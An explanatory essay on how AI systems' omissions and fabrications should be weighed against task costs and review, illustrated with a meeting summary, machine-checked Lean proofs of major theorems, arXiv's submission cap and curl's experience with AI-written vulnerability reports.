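# Omissions and fabrications: matching an AI system's errors to what a task can tolerate

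## Two kinds of error and what each one costs

An AI system that writes a summary, searches documents or classifies cases can leave out something true that belonged in the result or include something false. Statisticians call these errors false negatives and false positives; people who work with language models more often call them omissions and hallucinations. Reducing one usually increases the other, because a system that includes more doubtful material leaves out fewer true things but includes more false ones. Which error is more tolerable depends on the task. Missing a tumour on a scan may lead to a death, while a false alarm usually leads to a second scan. In a court filing, one invented precedent can get a lawyer sanctioned even if the rest of the brief is sound.

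### One meeting summary

Suppose a housing co-operative meets to discuss its roof. Someone who missed the meeting needs four facts from it:

- the members chose the cheaper of two bids
- the budget is £40,000
- the secretary will apply for the permit by 12 May
- tenants must get two weeks' notice before work starts

An AI system drafts the meeting summary. It records that the members chose the cheaper bid, that the budget is £14,000, and that the secretary will apply for the permit by 12 May. It also records that the scaffolding goes up on 1 June, although nobody at the meeting mentioned scaffolding.

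Each of these facts is an *item*, the unit for counting errors. The scaffolding date is a *fabrication*, an item in the output that is false or unsupported by the source. The notice period is an *omission*, a true and relevant item that the output leaves out. The budget is an *alteration*, a true item recorded wrongly, so the right fact is missing and a wrong one replaces it.

In a summary, support in the source matters more than truth, so the 1 June date is still a fabrication in a summary of this meeting even if the scaffolding does go up that day. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of hallucination in language models, applies the same standard to summaries. Its annotators examined 100 hallucinated statements from the summaries of capable models and found inserted material and substituted material in 49% each, with some overlap. Alterations can also be subtler than a wrong number. *DIAL-SUMMER*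 (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in summaries of conversations, has a category called "wrong linking" for summaries that wrongly connect things that did come up. The draft would have made this error if it had assigned the permit to the treasurer.

An evaluator has to decide how big an item is before counting anything. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives a workable definition: one self-contained claim that conveys a single idea, together with the least context a reader needs to interpret it. "The secretary will apply for the permit by 12 May" could count as one item or as two, a person and a deadline, and the choice would change the error rates.

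Omissions are harder to judge than fabrications because identifying one requires a view about what was worth writing down, not just a comparison with what was said. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) defines a hallucinated entity as one that appears in the generated summary but in neither the source nor a reference summary, and an omitted entity as one that appears in the reference summary but not in the generated one. A good summary leaves out most of a meeting. The system that Kirstein and colleagues built keeps about 40% of the facts it extracts, and ranks decisions highest. People and models disagree about importance without written criteria. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues had two leading AI models grade the importance of the same clinical details and got agreement barely above chance (a Cohen's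 kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, given a written rubric, reached 0.66. An omission rate is therefore hard to interpret without a stated standard of relevance.

### Precision, recall and the swapping labels

*Precision* is the share of items in the output that are correct. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of all correct and relevant items that appear in the output. Two of the roof summary's four items are correct, so its precision is 0.5. It contains two of the four facts the reader needed, so its recall is also 0.5.

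The wrong budget lowers both figures, because a scheme with only omissions and fabrications counts an alteration as one of each. Makhoul, Kubala and colleagues (2000) make this point in *Performance Measures For Information Extraction*, about software that pulls names and dates out of text. They call fabrications insertions, omissions deletions, and alterations substitutions. They propose adding up all three kinds of error and dividing by the number of items in the reference, which gives 3/4 for the roof summary, though they allow that an application might weight the kinds differently. They prefer this to the F-measure, a weighted mean of precision and recall, because the F-measure gives omissions and fabrications less weight than alterations.

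Omissions are false negatives and fabrications are false positives only when "positive" means "this item belongs in the output". For a checker whose job is to flag mistakes in the roof summary, "positive" means "this item is wrong". The invented scaffolding date was a false positive for the drafter, but if the checker passes it, that is a false negative. If the checker flags the permit deadline, which was correct, that is a false positive, or *false alarm*.

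The terms "false positive" and "false negative" cause confusion when people compare published figures. Kirstein and colleagues report that their automatic evaluator of summaries has an average false positive rate of 10.9% and a false negative rate of 7.8%. These rates measure how often the evaluator raises false alarms and overlooks errors, not how often the summaries invent things. Defining each error prevents this confusion, as *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does for the allocation of donor kidneys. In that paper, a false positive keeps a kidney in the standard sequence of offers when it should have left, and a false negative removes one that should have stayed.

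Most systems have a setting that controls how readily they include things, such as a score cut-off or a line in the prompt. Each setting produces one pair of error rates, called an *operating point*, and changing the setting lowers one rate and raises the other. A system can therefore have low recall only because someone chose a cautious setting.

The *base rate* is the share of true cases among everything examined, and it can wreck precision without any change in the system. Take a filter that keeps 90% of relevant documents and wrongly lets through 10% of irrelevant ones. If half the documents are relevant, its precision is 90%. If 100 in 10,000 are relevant, the filter keeps 90 of those along with 990 irrelevant ones, and precision is about 8%. Recall is 90% in both cases. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, give the general formula, with b for the base rate,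 t for the share of true cases kept and f for the share of false ones let through:

precision = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

Precision measured on a test set with equal numbers of true and false cases is a poor guide to how a system will perform when searching for something rare. Accuracy is even less useful, because when only 1% of cases are true, a system that rejects everything is right 99% of the time.

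### When to include a doubtful item

Suppose the recording is muffled and the system puts probability p on the claim that the members agreed a notice period. Should the claim go in? Let C_F be the cost of a fabrication and C_O the cost of an omission. If the item goes in, it is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it stays out, it was true with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_O. Including it is at least as good when

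(1 − p) × C_F ≤ p × C_O

Collecting the terms in p gives the inclusion rule:

p ≥ C_F / (C_F + C_O)

If an omission and a fabrication do equal harm, an item should go in when its probability of being true is above one half. If an omission does five times as much harm as a fabrication, the threshold drops to 1/6, so some items that are probably false should still go in. If a fabrication does five times as much harm as an omission, the threshold rises to 5/6.

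Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states this old result for any two-way classifier and stresses that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true, which people find odd. Elkan gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the result and add that base rates and costs are interchangeable, so doubling the share of positive cases has the same effect on decisions as doubling the cost of a miss.

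Correct decisions can also have costs, since a true alarm still leads to treatment that somebody pays for. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to stroke, gives a general form that includes these costs. C_F becomes the extra cost of accepting a false case over rejecting it, and C_O becomes the extra cost of rejecting a true case over accepting it. The formula for the threshold stays the same. As the stroke probability in the paper's cost model rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the best threshold for treating a recording as positive falls from 0.381 to 0.218.

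Few people can say offhand how bad an omission is, but many can say how sure they would need to be before acting. The rule also works in reverse, so their answer shows how bad they consider an omission relative to the opposite error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 0.8/0.2 = 4. A manager could similarly say how sure they would want to be of a deadline before it went into the minutes.

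Costs need not be financial (Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness), but they must be measured from a common baseline. Elkan found that a well-known loan dataset breaks this requirement. Its cost table assigns a cost to turning away a good customer and none to turning away a bad one, though the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. Costs also vary from item to item. Leaving out the notice period might land the co-operative in a legal dispute, but leaving out who brought the biscuits will not, so a single C_O averages very different costs.

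The rule needs an accurate probability p, but many classifiers produce scores that are too close to 0 or 1. Elkan notes that one common type still ranks cases correctly, so one can find a good cut-off by experiment, and Ling and Sheng describe a method that does this using only a reliable ranking. A language model drafting prose usually gives no probability for each sentence, so the rule is mostly a guide to how inclusive its instructions should be. The model can also include an item and mark it as uncertain, an option the rule doesn't cover. Marking the item makes it less harmful if false, and so lowers the threshold for including it.

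### What a reviewer changes

Most AI drafts pass through a *filter* before anyone relies on them: a person, a program or another model that checks the output. What matters then is the errors that survive. A filter has a *catch rate* for each kind of error, the share that it finds and corrects, and checking takes time. The expected loss from a draft is

loss = (surviving fabrications × C_F) + (surviving omissions × C_O) + (items checked × cost per check)

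The catch rate is probably higher for fabrications than for omissions, because only a fabrication appears on the page. A reviewer who sees "1 June" in the roof summary wonders where it came from and checks the recording, but nothing prompts anyone to look for a missing notice period. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, makes the same argument about legal work. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation in a legal database, but a controlling precedent that the tool missed leaves no trace in the draft, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research the tool was meant to do.

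Chen and colleagues come close to proving this. They assume a reviewer who can correctly judge whether any item they name belongs in the draft. Every fabrication is already in the draft, so the reviewer can expose each one with a single question. But two meetings could match on everything in the draft and differ only in that the members of one also agreed a notice period, which the draft doesn't mention. Unless the reviewer thinks to ask about a notice period, the review will go the same way for both meetings. The reviewer therefore can't certify that the draft is complete without testing every possible item or having some independent guarantee of coverage.

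Review that only deletes can therefore correct fabrications but not omissions. If the reviewer deletes only false items, each round raises precision or leaves it unchanged, and recall stays the same. After ten rounds, a summary that left out the notice period may have very few false items, but it will still lack the notice period. In practice, recall can also fall, because a reviewer who deletes a true item by mistake creates an omission.

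Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot discharge a lawyer's duty to catch omissions "even in principle". That seems too strong if it means that reviewers can't notice them. Chen and colleagues are more careful. They show that nobody can certify the absence of omissions by local review, but they say that a reviewer may still spot one. A member who attended the meeting may well remember the notice period. Even someone who wasn't there can see that a summary covers only five of the six points on the agenda, though they still have to find out what was said about the sixth. Williams also points out that when the material is a fixed set of documents, as in legal discovery, the total is known and recall is at least measurable. The argument is strongest when the reviewer has only the draft and no list of what it should contain.

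A reviewer can also look for omissions. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI tools that write clinical notes, describes this as a different process from ordinary review, not just a stricter one. It takes longer, and the reviewer can introduce false information when proposing additions.

### A worked example

Suppose two drafts are based on a source with 20 true and relevant items. Draft A has precision 0.9 and recall 0.9, so it contains 18 of the true items. These make up 90% of the draft, which therefore has 20 items, 2 of them fabrications. Draft B has precision 0.6 and recall 0.98, so on average it contains 19.6 true items and 13.1 fabrications, for a total of 32.7 items. Both drafts could easily come from one model at two operating points.

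The reviewer catches 90% of fabrications and 10% of omissions, and each check costs 0.05, in the same units as the errors.

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Items to check | 20 | 32.7 |
| Fabrications before review | 2 | 13.1 |
| Fabrications after review | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Omissions before review | 2 | 0.4 |
| Omissions after review | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| Cost of checking | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Loss if C_F = 1 and C_O = 5 | 10.2 | 4.7 |
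| Loss if C_F = 5 and C_O = 1 | 3.8 | 8.5 |

When omissions do more harm than fabrications, draft B is much better, even though four in ten of its items are false. Nearly all of draft A's loss (9.0 out of 10.2) comes from its two omissions, which the reviewer rarely finds. If the harms are swapped, draft A is better, because even a reviewer who catches 90% of draft B's fabrications misses more than one.

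B's advantage depends on the review. If an omission still counts five times as much as a fabrication (C_F = 1, C_O = 5) but there is no review, the losses are 12.0 for A and 15.1 for B, so the cautious draft, A, is better. Without review, an omission would have to count about seven times as much as a fabrication before B came out ahead, compared with 1.2 times with review.

The inclusion rule changes for the same reason. In the threshold formula, C_F and C_O now count only the costs that remain after review, and the cost of a check is added to C_F in the numerator. If C_O is 5 and C_F is 1 before review, the threshold falls from 0.17 to about 0.03, so an item with a one-in-thirty chance of being true is worth including. That threshold would be too low for minutes, but it is sensible for a list of leads that someone will follow up.

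These results assume catch rates of 90% and 10%, which were chosen to show the effect. The evidence on the real rates is mixed. Fox and colleagues found AI checkers close to guessing on omissions, but they also cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. If the reviewer caught 90% of both kinds, draft A would be the better choice even with omissions at five times the cost, by 2.2 to 3.1. With the other figures unchanged, draft B remains preferable until the reviewer catches about 78% of omissions, or only about 41% of fabrications.

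The second condition is the main concern because the calculation assumes the reviewer catches the same share of false items in a draft of 33 items with 13 false ones as in a draft of 20 with 2. A tired reader of the longer draft may not manage that. The calculation also assumes the reviewer never strikes a true item.

The burden of checking looks minor in the table, but it may fall on someone other than the person who chose the draft. Someone who sends out draft B benefits from its high recall but leaves the recipient to weed out thirteen false items. Williams describes a similar imbalance in the New York courts, where people who use AI and have no lawyer take on duties of review when they sign a filing, though they are the least able to carry them out.

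Before judging an error rate, one has to ask how much harm an omission would do in each case, and how much a fabrication would do if nobody caught it. One also has to ask who checks the output, whether they know anything about the source beyond what the draft contains, and who pays for the checking.

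## Mathematics with machine-checked proofs

Mathematics offers the strongest case for letting an AI system generate freely and filtering its output afterwards. The filter is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. The projects below all use one called Lean. Barring a bug, Lean catches every invalid proof, and the checking takes computer time rather than a reader's time.

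### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

Take a small theorem: the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's language: for all natural numbers m and n, if m is even and n is even, then m + n is even.
2. A person or a model writes a proof, which may draw on earlier theorems. Here m = 2a and n = 2b for some a and b, so m + n = 2(a + b).
3. Lean expands the proof into a version with every step explicit, including steps that a textbook would skip.
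4. A small program inside Lean, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from fixed rules and that the last one reaches the statement from step 1. The result is a pass or a fail.

Fluent writing doesn't affect whether the proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof. A model could write a persuasive argument that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, but the kernel would reject any proof of it because no valid chain of steps leads to that conclusion.

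Lean has two loopholes. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof while they work on other parts, and they can add axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Either would let anyone "prove" anything, but a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any leftover "sorry". A finished proof should depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics, also uses.

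### What a failed attempt costs

When the kernel rejects a proof, the loss is the computer time that went into writing and checking it. Nobody has to read the proof, and no later theorem builds on it. In the inclusion rule, the cost of a fabrication after review falls to nearly zero, which leaves

p ≥ cost of an attempt / C_O

where C_O is the value of a proof that nobody would otherwise have found. If an attempt costs $300 and the proof would be worth $30,000 to someone, a 1% chance of success is enough to justify trying.

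An omission in this setting is a proof that exists but that the system doesn't find. It usually does little harm, because the problem stays open. It would do harm if people took "no proof found" as evidence that a conjecture was false or out of reach. They shouldn't, because attempts fail for many reasons. *h1* (2026) describes a proof-search system and its runs on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All 16 runs on Erdős Problem 125 ended in timeout errors from the interface to Lean. The paper counts errors as failures, which is the right way to score a tool, but these failures are almost no evidence about the problem itself.

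### Two large proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Its history shows how much work wrong proofs create when people have to check them. A prize announced in 1908 drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and several mathematicians checked it intensively for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

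In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set dozens of its Claude agents to *formalize* the proof, which means rewriting it so that Lean can check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* is the announcement, and *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* is a longer account with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved them to a platform that keeps a graph of which statements depend on which. The agents finished there in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens and producing 13 million lines of Lean and 29,511 theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

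The agents also wrote false statements. They reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, but the reviews could miss errors. On the last morning, one agent found a counterexample to a lemma that another had passed, by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. The kernel would have rejected any proof of that lemma, so the final theorem didn't depend on the reviews, which mainly saved the agents from wasting effort.

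Because the platform had checked each theorem separately, the team then recompiled everything from source as one project. The build includes a test that fails if the final theorem depends on anything beyond the three standard axioms. They also ran a second kernel, written independently in another programming language, to guard against a bug in Lean's own. A clean build takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores, but anyone with the hardware can repeat it without understanding the proof.

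Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, took on a much longer text. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents produced a complete Lean version of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. People had a larger part than in the Fermat project, with engineers and mathematicians directing the agents throughout. The project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 contributors and includes the blueprint from which the agents started.

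The work also exposed errors that human readers had missed, or had left uncorrected in print, for decades. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that its team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton and colleagues found an issue in a published argument and used a different one.

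### How often attempts succeed

Both projects started from proofs that mathematicians already accepted. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's result but a great deal about what formalization can now do. Success rates for formalizing known proofs are very different from those for solving open problems, so neither is a good estimate of the other.

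*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that its system, given two recent papers on Erdős problems and a file of seven theorems to prove, formalized the known proofs of all seven. The researchers chose the papers themselves, though, and seven theorems is a small sample.

For open problems, the most useful figure comes from a run that tried everything in a collection. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved problems, describes how an earlier team ran a proof-search agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had formalized by then. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%. This rate is per statement, not per problem, because some statements were parts of a single problem or variants of different strength. No one had selected the statements for difficulty or interest.

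If people had to check the proofs, a 2.5% success rate would be hopeless, because they would have to work through about 38 failures for each success. Lean does the checking instead, so the main constraint is money. If each attempt had cost $300, the spending cap in some of the *h1* runs, the nine results would have cost about $12,000 each. Published costs can understate the expense because *h1*, like earlier work, reports cost conditional on success. All 16 attempts at Problem 125 failed, so it has no cost figure.

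Many projects publish only successes, or a ratio that looks like a success rate but isn't one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, discusses a project in which AI screened 700 Erdős conjectures labelled "open" and human experts evaluated its output. The headline figure was 13 out of 700, but the 13 include answers the AI found in existing literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were still open. The survey also notes that the public list of AI work on Erdős problems doesn't record how many problems people tried, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

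### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) stresses this limit in its account of the steps from an informal problem to a verdict. The kernel's catch rate is therefore zero for errors in which the formal statement differs from the intended one.

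It is easy to misstate a theorem when formalizing it. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so if someone formalized Fermat's Last Theorem as "no natural numbers satisfy the equation" without requiring them to be positive, the statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A model could then produce a valid one-line disproof of "Fermat's Last Theorem". Subtraction can also cause errors, because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives and 2 − 5 evaluates to 0. A mistake can also make a theorem vacuously true by giving it conditions that no number can meet.

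*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems stated in Lean, classifies such errors and links to corrections in its own files. Some came from a missing pair of brackets or from the way Lean represents types and operators. In other cases, the Lean statement had the wrong quantifier (such as "for some" instead of "for all") or lacked a hypothesis from the source.

Sometimes the original question is flawed. *Formal Conjectures* cites Erdős Problem 728 as a case where the source text was clearly not as intended or contained a mathematical error. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution found in the literature. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced the formal proof in January 2026. Lean could verify the proof but could not determine what Erdős had meant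 to ask.

The main safeguard is to keep the theorem's statement short and separate from its proof. In *The Herzog–Schönheim Conjecture for Solvable Groups* (2026), one file states the theorem using only Mathlib and a definition copied from *Formal Conjectures*, so a reader can audit the statement without reading the proof. A tool called Comparator then confirms that the proof establishes exactly the statement in that file. *FrontierMath Erdős* counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the submission. Anthropic ran the same tool on its Fermat proof and derived Mathlib's existing version of the theorem from its own.

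Comparator can only compare one formal statement with another, so somebody still has to compare the reference file with the mathematics. AI can help with this. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) had an AI system audit formal statements against the papers they came from. The system was prompted to look for subtle errors, including errors in definitions, and for unexpectedly simple proofs or disproofs. If the formal version of a theorem from a leading journal has a three-line proof, it probably states something different from the original theorem.

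How well this guard works depends on the theorem. Anyone who knows some Lean can check one line about whole numbers. The classification of finite simple groups lists 26 exceptional groups and 18 infinite families in its conclusion, and an error in any of their definitions could change the theorem's meaning. Theorem names can also mislead. Anthropic's proof contains theorems labelled "Ribet" and "Mazur", after the mathematicians who proved them, but only in the restricted versions that the argument needs. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. The final result is unaffected, but someone who reused one of these theorems could wrongly assume from its name that it was the general version.

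### Papers that no program checks

Even a correct formal proof may have to wait for human attention. When Anthropic asked Claude what might keep the Fermat proof out of Mathlib, Claude's reasons included that the proof was unreadable as mathematics and that Mathlib already had over 2,600 open contributions. Most research papers have no formal proof, and in many fields nobody could write one.

arXiv, the largest server for papers that haven't yet been through peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to screen submissions. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its response, adds that the last of these months generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter has been limited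 to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time.

The stated reason for the cap is that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few people far above it, but AI tools have removed that limit. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out what is reasonable and improves its moderation tools. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a small proportion of authors take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time with low-quality papers, so good papers can wait days or weeks. arXiv also complains of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of single studies split into several articles. A proof checker would be little help against these papers because they needn't contain anything false.

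Lean checks proofs automatically, but volunteers have to check the papers submitted to arXiv. An author can produce a weak paper in an afternoon with AI and leave a volunteer to check it, much as maintainers of open-source software have to check AI-written bug reports. arXiv's cap reduces this work but applies regardless of quality, so it also creates omissions, because an author's third paper of the month has to wait however good it is. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have, not on how much science people are doing. Rejected submissions also count towards the cap, so an author who misjudges what moderators will accept loses a slot.

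Submissions to arXiv didn't fall in the cap's first month. The site received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with the growth of about 3% a month that doubles submissions in two years. One month is too short to show whether the cap slowed growth, but the cap applies to each submitter separately, so it sets no maximum for the total.

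## AI-written vulnerability reports to open-source projects

Maintainers of open-source software are in much the same position as arXiv's moderators, but they take a bigger risk when they turn submissions away. Anyone can search a project's public code for a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm, and report it to the maintainers. Many maintainers are volunteers, and AI tools have made the reports easy to write.

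Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three vulnerability reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once. Robinson also says that many people who submit reports can't answer follow-up questions about the flaws they describe.

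The best public figures on AI-written vulnerability reports come from curl, a program and code library for transferring data over networks. It has about 176,000 lines of code and more than twenty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, has written about these reports throughout 2025 and 2026.

### How curl's reports changed

In April 2019 curl began paying people who reported vulnerabilities, through a *bug bounty* on the platform HackerOne. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). By then the reports had become much worse. About 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine. At roughly two reports a week, that is two or three genuine vulnerabilities in half a year.

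In the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg analyzes one fabricated report. It placed the vulnerability in a function that doesn't exist, described a crash that doesn't happen, and included a made-up debugging session as evidence. Such details used to suggest that the reporter had done some work. Reporters can now generate them with a language model with almost no effort, and maintainers have to check them to find out that they are false.

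The curl maintainers tried banning offenders, requiring reporters to disclose their use of AI, and shaming them in public. Stenberg later estimated that 30–70% of submissions were slop, though he said the exact rate is hard to assess. The bounty officially ended on 31 January 2026, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), so fabricated reports could no longer earn money from curl.

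The project also left HackerOne, found GitHub a poor substitute, and went back in March. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem in the reports received since then, and that 15–16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. More of the other reports described real bugs than before. Reports were also arriving about twice as often as in 2025.

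The maintainers' workload still increased. At the 2025 rates, ten weeks would bring about 20 reports, one of them a vulnerability. At the spring 2026 rates, the same period would bring about 40, six of them vulnerabilities. Precision tripled, but the number of reports that weren't vulnerabilities nearly doubled, from about 19 to 34. Each report also took longer to handle. Stenberg estimates that the work takes hours to days per report and notes that better reports take more time, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

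Better tools probably contributed more to the improvement than the end of curl's bounty did. When Stenberg ran an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend, and closing curl's bounty can't explain the improvement in those projects.

The curl maintainers took all of July off from vulnerability reports and spent the time on holidays, features awaiting review, and neglected parts of the code. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The first release after June fixed nine vulnerabilities in curl's own code, and the next, on 14 October, fixed 22, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

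With the pause, the curl team deliberately accepted omissions, or at least delays, in exchange for a month without checking reports. Anyone who found a flaw in July had to wait until August to report it, and Stenberg admitted that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. Paying support customers kept their access to the team, but no new customers signed up to get it. Stenberg took this as a sign that companies using curl weren't worried, though it could also mean that few of them had noticed the pause.

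Since 26 October the project has handled vulnerabilities of low and medium severity in public, as Stenberg mentions in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Reporters file them as open issues on GitHub, and only flaws rated high or critical stay private until there is a fix. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Each report takes as much work as before, but outsiders can now help assess it and write the fix. However, attackers can also read about these flaws before users have the fixed version. Stenberg acknowledges this risk and calls the policy part of a survival strategy.

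### Two batches and what counts as a hit

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public straight away. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what happened when someone with access ran it over curl's code and sent the project a report listing five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After some hours of work, curl's security team agreed with one, which it rated low in severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already covers.

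According to the notes on method, the AI had re-checked every candidate against the source code before listing it. That check can establish what the code does, but recognizing the three false positives required consulting the documentation to see what curl promises its users.

The second batch came from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up for it. curl joined at the end of October. Early on 5 November, the project received an automated email headed "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. Stenberg filed them as separate issues over several days to avoid swamping the team.

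| Maintainers' verdict | May, Mythos | November, OSS Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Reverse of the truth | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |
| Precision if the item is a vulnerability | 20% | 11% |
| Precision if the item is any real defect | 40% | 91% |

Which batch looks better depends on what counts as a correct finding. The May batch was nearly twice as precise as the November one if only vulnerabilities count, but less than half as precise if any real defect counts. The May batch had five findings, so one changed verdict would move either of its figures by 20 percentage points. The Mythos document also described about twenty ordinary bugs that it didn't call vulnerabilities. Stenberg found barely any false positives among them, so counting those as well would bring May's precision close to 90%.

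Both definitions are reasonable, but they suit different decisions. The 91% is the relevant figure for judging whether a scanner finds real problems. The 11% matters to whoever handles security reports, because calling a finding a "vulnerability" starts a procedure. The team has to judge the severity, and if it confirms the flaw, it must obtain an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, write an advisory, and work out which past versions are affected. Users then have to act on the advisory. Stenberg concluded that the findings were of high quality but that the "vulnerability" label was applied "way too eager[ly]". If Anthropic had sent the 45 as ordinary bug reports, there would have been little to object to except their length.

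The curl project had recently decided to be stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, partly because AI tools were finding problems that depend on combinations of options nobody would use. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, so the 11% isn't directly comparable with the spring's 15–16%. A project could lower a scanner's precision further just by raising its threshold again.

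Calling the findings "real defects" somewhat overstates their value. Stenberg notes that users usually report a problem because they have run into it, but these problems were mostly theoretical. The maintainers still had to deal with 41 of them, and 11 were unfixed when he wrote. Some of the suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. He was considering whether curl should keep participating if later batches were equally trivial.

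One finding recommended replacing curl's correct behaviour with an inferior version, which would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Most false findings waste a few hours, but this one could have made curl less secure if a tired maintainer had accepted the patch. A single figure for C_F, the cost of a fabrication, would therefore hide the worst case in the batch.

### Why maintainers can't ignore the reports

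Stenberg says that the AI-written reports are now mostly accurate, though too wordy, and that a vulnerability is just as dangerous when an AI finds it. This is his answer to the many people who dislike AI and advise him to ignore the slop.

The clearest example is a flaw that Luna Tong of Anthropic found with OSS Scanner and reported to curl on 15 September 2026. The security team confirmed it within hours and rated its severity high, the second most serious of curl's four levels. The project had published only two others at that level since 2021. Stenberg considers it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, though he thinks a real attack would be very difficult. The team shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six and shipped the fix on 14 October.

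If checking a report takes eight hours and one report in 300 reveals a flaw this serious, finding each such flaw would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work. That would overwhelm a small team, but it is probably worth it given the harm that a serious flaw could do across twenty billion installations. The maintainers do the checking while curl's users bear the risk, but the expected-loss formula adds the two burdens together as though they fell on one party.

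Ignoring a report leaves the flaw in place. Other people run the same tools on the same code, which is why maintainers get so many duplicate reports, and some of those people are attackers. If curl refuses to register a minor vulnerability, the reporter can appeal within the CVE programme and have someone else register it. Some of the maintainers also sell support for curl under contracts that oblige them to provide secure releases.

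The reporter, meanwhile, pays very little. In an example Stenberg quotes from the company Contrast Security, an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having security engineers spend half an hour on each finding would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much. Half an hour is well below the hours or days Stenberg reports for curl.

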